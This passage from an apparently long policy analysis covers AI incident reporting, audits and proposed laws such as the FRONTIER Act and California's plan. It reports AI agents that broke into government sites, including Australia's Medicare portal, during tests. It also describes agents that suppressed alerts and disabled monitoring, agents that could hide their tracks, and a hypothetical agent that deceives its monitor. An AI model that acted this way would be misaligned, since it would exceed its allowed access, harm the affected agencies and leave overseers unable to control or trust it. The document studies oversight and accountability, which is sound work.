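
Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. He confirmed that agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and said OpenAI knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public. The company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025.

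Kwon promised that in future OpenAI would notify those affected immediately, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. As evidence, he said the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. The state government could settle that from its own records.

Officials and the company may disagree about what the agents saw. OpenAI says they reached no personal health records or sensitive data. Bonta's office refers to alleged access to government databases "storing sensitive health information", which might mean the Medicare portal or another system. Both statements could be true if a database held sensitive records but the agents read only the statistics. The Australian government's review of the breach could check the portal's logs to see what the agents read. The review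 is also considering whether the hack broke Australian law.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. The accounts of the day describe only public evidence, so anything the committee may have heard in private is unknown.

### Did the law require anyone to report these incidents?

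Australia had no reporting duty designed for incidents like the Medicare breach. Its government is now considering one for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it.

California's law applies to OpenAI wherever the victim is, but the breach probably fell outside it because nobody was hurt and no account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI could have met the 15-day limit by reporting to Californian officials when it sent its email, but only if it had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. For any discovery date in August, the email would have been too late for New York's 72-hour limit and the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

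The Hugging Face attack might qualify in California under the clause on deception, and its status under EU law is unsettled. Anthropic's breaches probably fall outside California's definition unless the models deceived the company. The breaches are more likely to qualify under EU law, since Anthropic signed the code and one of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, was a commercial product. That would largely depend on whether the AI Office considered a breach during a test "serious".

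The episode that most closely matches California's definition has attracted much less attention. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened in ordinary work and not in a test designed to provoke it, whether it met the definition would depend on whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report to California an episode confined to its own computers, but not a break-in at a foreign health agency.

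The state's first anonymised report, due in 2027, may show how developers interpret the definition. If it includes no incidents for 2026, OpenAI must have reported none of its 80 or more losses of control, presumably because it judged that none qualified.

### Incidents that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Hugging Face, a technology company, was monitoring its systems and had AI to help it analyse the attack. Services Australia learned of its breach by email. A small business or a town council would probably have done no better than Services Australia, and an agent that hides its tracks could escape detection by both its developer and its victim.

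A long list of incidents may reflect a thorough search. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to review about 50 petabytes of data. That works out to about $3 per GPU-hour, which is a plausible price. OpenAI's record looks worse than its rivals' partly because it has searched so intensively since July. Anthropic reports the size of its search in transcripts, not petabytes, so outsiders can't compare the two. Nobody independent has confirmed what either search would catch.

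An auditor could estimate how many breaches a developer's review misses by planting 50 imitation breaches in the developer's logs without telling the reviewers where they are. If the review found 35 of them, its catch rate would be about 70%, so a review that had found 80 real incidents would have missed roughly 34 more. The true number missed would be higher if real breaches were harder to spot than planted ones, as they would be whenever an agent had tried to hide its actions.

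## Should verified reporting be compulsory?

An auditor would need access to a developer's logs to plant imitation breaches, and most developers can still refuse. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the EU's AI Office can already demand documents and run its own tests on a model. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, British MPs, Californian officials and Anthropic's chief executive proposed further compulsory measures. Britain's Prime Minister also set out to negotiate an international agreement.

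### The five proposals

*Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes the broadest powers. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, a new regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. These powers would apply during development, so they could cover an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

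Governor Gavin Newsom released California's plan on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed private organisations would turn them into tests and assess the major developers continuously. The organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

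CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists recommendations that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Officials would need that figure to enforce the plan's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement. An auditor could check the figure against the scheduler's records if the company had labelled its research jobs honestly.

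Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Act's duties grow with a developer's size. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its safety framework. One that spent at least $10 billion and took in more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who would judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

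The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. On 15 September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits. It had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

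On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and embedded evaluators would have almost as much access as employees. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, so that people could study it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could verify the wait by comparing the date training ended with the dates of later research jobs.

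The British government's plan is the least developed. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Under the compact, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. 10 Downing Street says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

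| Proposal | Who verifies | At what stage | Access | Who is told | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce and AISI to advise | Development, release and any material change | "Meaningful" access, backed by law | The regulator | A pause in training or testing, a ban on release, or suspension of a service |
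| California | Licensed private organisations, which the state might assign | Training, development and deployment | Whatever access the assessment needs | State regulators, without redactions | An immediate shutdown order in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yearly, and continuously for the largest | Unredacted records at any time for the verifier | A Commerce Department official and attorneys general; the public gets a redacted audit | Fines, or an emergency order to suspend development, release or internal use |
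| Amodei | An agency or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Start of training, start of internal use, and release | Close to an employee's for embedded evaluators | The authorities; the public hears of serious incidents | An order blocking training, internal use or release |
| G20 plan | Independent experts | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated | Governments and the public | Still to be negotiated |

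The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill ties such a risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have argued that its agents posed no such risk. California's test is easier to meet because it includes a serious risk of losing control.

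The Commons committee's regulator could act earlier than either, but a regulator with that much discretion can also make serious mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better than Amodei's principles do. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to the courts.

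### Where the companies and governments stand

Anthropic wants more binding rules than the other three companies that testified in London. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but argues that a single company could endanger the public by backing out, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

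OpenAI supports a narrower set of duties, mainly incident reporting and audits. According to Infobae, Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that voluntary commitments alone were not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models.

Both companies could benefit from rules that bind their competitors. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a serious loss when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law could make rivals accept similar delays. The argument may still be sound, because a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. But legislators should not let either company draft the rules, since both have an interest in what they say.

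Google DeepMind has good reason to emphasize standards. A legal duty to test for loss of control has little effect until people agree on what the test should involve, and a shared standard could spare developers from running a different test for each country. But a developer can ignore a standard unless a law or a customer requires it. California's plan would combine legal requirements and standards, with state standards that refer to national and international ones.

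Meta's Rob Sherman pointed to Britain's existing regulators, which know their own fields. A medicines regulator, for example, is better placed than a new AI body to judge a diagnostic tool. But no sector regulator supervises a developer's internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began. The Joint Committee on Human Rights goes further than the business committee and wants a single statutory body to oversee the whole AI supply chain, with power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That body would also have to deal with issues like biometric profiling, and could have little time for a handful of frontier developers.

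The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments because it fears that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Voluntary arrangements can also change within weeks, whereas a statute may take years to amend. On China, Amodei replies that tighter export controls would preserve America's lead and give its companies room to be careful. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and wrote in September that AI needs only a "strong and smart" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Relying on the president alone would leave the public with no way to check his judgement.

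Others think even Amodei's principles are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing a ban would also require verification, since officials would need to know what each company was training.

### Five objections

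The first objection is that testing is too immature to certify safety, and Google's Alice Friend came close to saying this in New York. That is true, and it is a particular problem for the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of mass death.

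However, the immaturity of testing is a weak argument against compulsory reporting, though a good one against safety certificates. Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus, the model can do it, even if the test was crude. A law could require independent tests and let a regulator act on the failures without asking anyone to certify the models that pass. Reports of incidents, release decisions and computing use don't need certification either.

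There are also too few auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the first yearly audits within about a year of becoming law, and its verifiers would have to prove their independence from an industry in which many qualified people used to work. Demand is limited, though, because few companies are large enough to be covered. If six developers each needed three assessments a year as large as Apollo Research's at OpenAI, which takes six people four months, the work would occupy 36 people full time. The field could probably find that many auditors within a few years, and a legal deadline would give firms a reason to train them.

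Until then, legislators could begin with the largest developers and let auditors report openly what they lacked the time or skill to examine. Legislators should probably avoid California's idea of a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. It would tax the work the state wants more of and encourage companies to choose cheaper audits.

Le Pogam raises the third objection, that only established companies can afford compliance and the lawyers it requires. If an audit costs $1 million a year, a company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would spend 0.3% of its three-year AI budget on audits. But it might have earned only $50 million in those three years, and the audits would take 6% of that. Such a company would notice the cost, although a start-up below the thresholds would pay nothing.

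The thresholds create a different risk, because the bill lets officials raise them but not lower them. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

The fourth objection is that a central collection of safety reports would attract thieves. One government database could describe the worst unrepaired weaknesses of every frontier developer. Government systems are vulnerable to attack. In November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took services offline because of a cyberattack that, according to LBC, Burnham said AI tools had enabled. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit reports, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, and each one who did would give attackers another target.

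Regulators can read dangerous methods on the developer's premises and keep only the finding, the repair deadline and a hash that identifies the full document. Model weights never need to leave the company. This would make a theft from the regulator much less damaging, but inspectors would have to travel, and the developer would have to keep the originals for as long as the regulator might need them.

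Finally, a formal pass might make customers and politicians too confident. A newspaper can easily turn "the auditor found no material deviation" into "the model is safe". thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any reporting rules, and notes that Anthropic has one framework for SB 53 and a separate safety policy. California and the FRONTIER Act would both set minimum standards, which would make it harder to pass an audit against a lax document.

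The law can also discourage meaningless passes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Amodei would keep companies liable for carelessness even when they had complied with every rule, so a pass wouldn't be a complete defence in court. People could still misread a pass under either measure, so an auditor should state what she did not test and when her conclusion expires in the same paragraph as the conclusion itself.

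### Should reports go to a regulator, a legislature or both?

The proposals mostly send detailed findings to officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and, every six months, a report on the use of emergency powers. GAO would report every year to two congressional committees on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The audits themselves would go to the Commerce Department and to attorneys general, so members of Congress would see only the redacted public version.

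Officials should receive the full reports because they can employ specialists and act quickly. But they may ignore a report or conceal it, and a legislature that sees only the regulator's summary may never find out. Giving legislators the full reports would not solve this, since few of them could interpret the logs and many more people would know the secrets.

A better arrangement would give the regulator the full report and the legislature one page about each model, naming the company. The page would state whether an outsider tested the model before release, how many days the test lasted, what access the company refused, what failures remained and when the company promised to fix them. The auditor would write the page, and the company could dispute it but not edit it.

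Larkfield, the fictional developer, released a model in May 2028. The page for that model might say that its monitor had missed 25 of 200 false status reports and that a repair was due by 1 August. In August, a legislator with no technical training could ask whether Larkfield had made the repair. Larkfield would have to answer before September, when one of its agents deceived the monitor in the same way. A legislator could not ask this question using only the anonymised yearly reports that the state laws provide.

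Legislators could use the same pages to compare companies and to see whether the regulator had acted on bad findings. If the regulator had done nothing within, say, 30 days, the auditor could be allowed to brief the committee in private. For harder questions, the committee could hire a specialist adviser or turn to an audit office, though its members still couldn't judge for themselves whether a test was difficult enough.

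### When national rules conflict

The committee's bill would conflict with American policy if the American government insisted on testing models before AISI did. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to allow this. A company can now agree to that request without breaking British law, but if Parliament made testing compulsory, the company might have to delay its British release. If the American government also turned its request into an export restriction, the company might be unable to release the model in Britain at all.

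Export controls aimed at China could cause the same problem by accident. Amodei wants Congress to cut off China's remote access to data centres and to protect model weights and secret algorithms. A loosely drafted rule could stop a British evaluator in London from examining an American model, so it would need an exemption for allied testing institutes. Without one, the evaluator could work at the company's American offices or send questions to a model held in a secure enclave, without receiving the weights. Britain could also accept an American test if AISI received the full logs, but it would then depend on the American government's willingness to share them.

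Britain also has less influence than the committee's list of powers suggests. A developer could sell in larger markets first, and a ban on British sales would not protect Britain from a model running in California. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal did so during a test, so an Australian sales ban would not have kept it out. Britain needs other governments to control what developers based in their countries do internally, which is the best argument for Burnham's compact.

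In the United States, the main conflict is between Congress and the states. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, argues that a uniform standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

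Anthropic seems to have moved towards Newsom's position. Its earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have let states regulate only subjects outside the safety functions that a federal law covered. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly be a floor for safety regulation and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Congress passes a weak law, a floor would let California keep a stronger one.

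The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January. The last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. They may prefer a stronger bill, but President Trump could veto it.

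California is more likely to act first. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and considers a court challenge a greater danger to it than Congress. If the FRONTIER Act returned and passed unchanged, California's emergency shutdown power might survive because it is not obviously a rule about transparency, verification or reporting, though a court would probably have to decide.

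The business committee wants ministers to publish objectives for the G20 within three months, covering model access, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. It also insists that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. This is wise, because G20 agreements are not legally binding and the American government has shown little interest in this one. A modest agreement could still help if countries adopted one form for reporting incidents and agreed when to accept each other's tests. It would help most if it also guaranteed each member's testing institute access to models before their release, wherever the developer is based.
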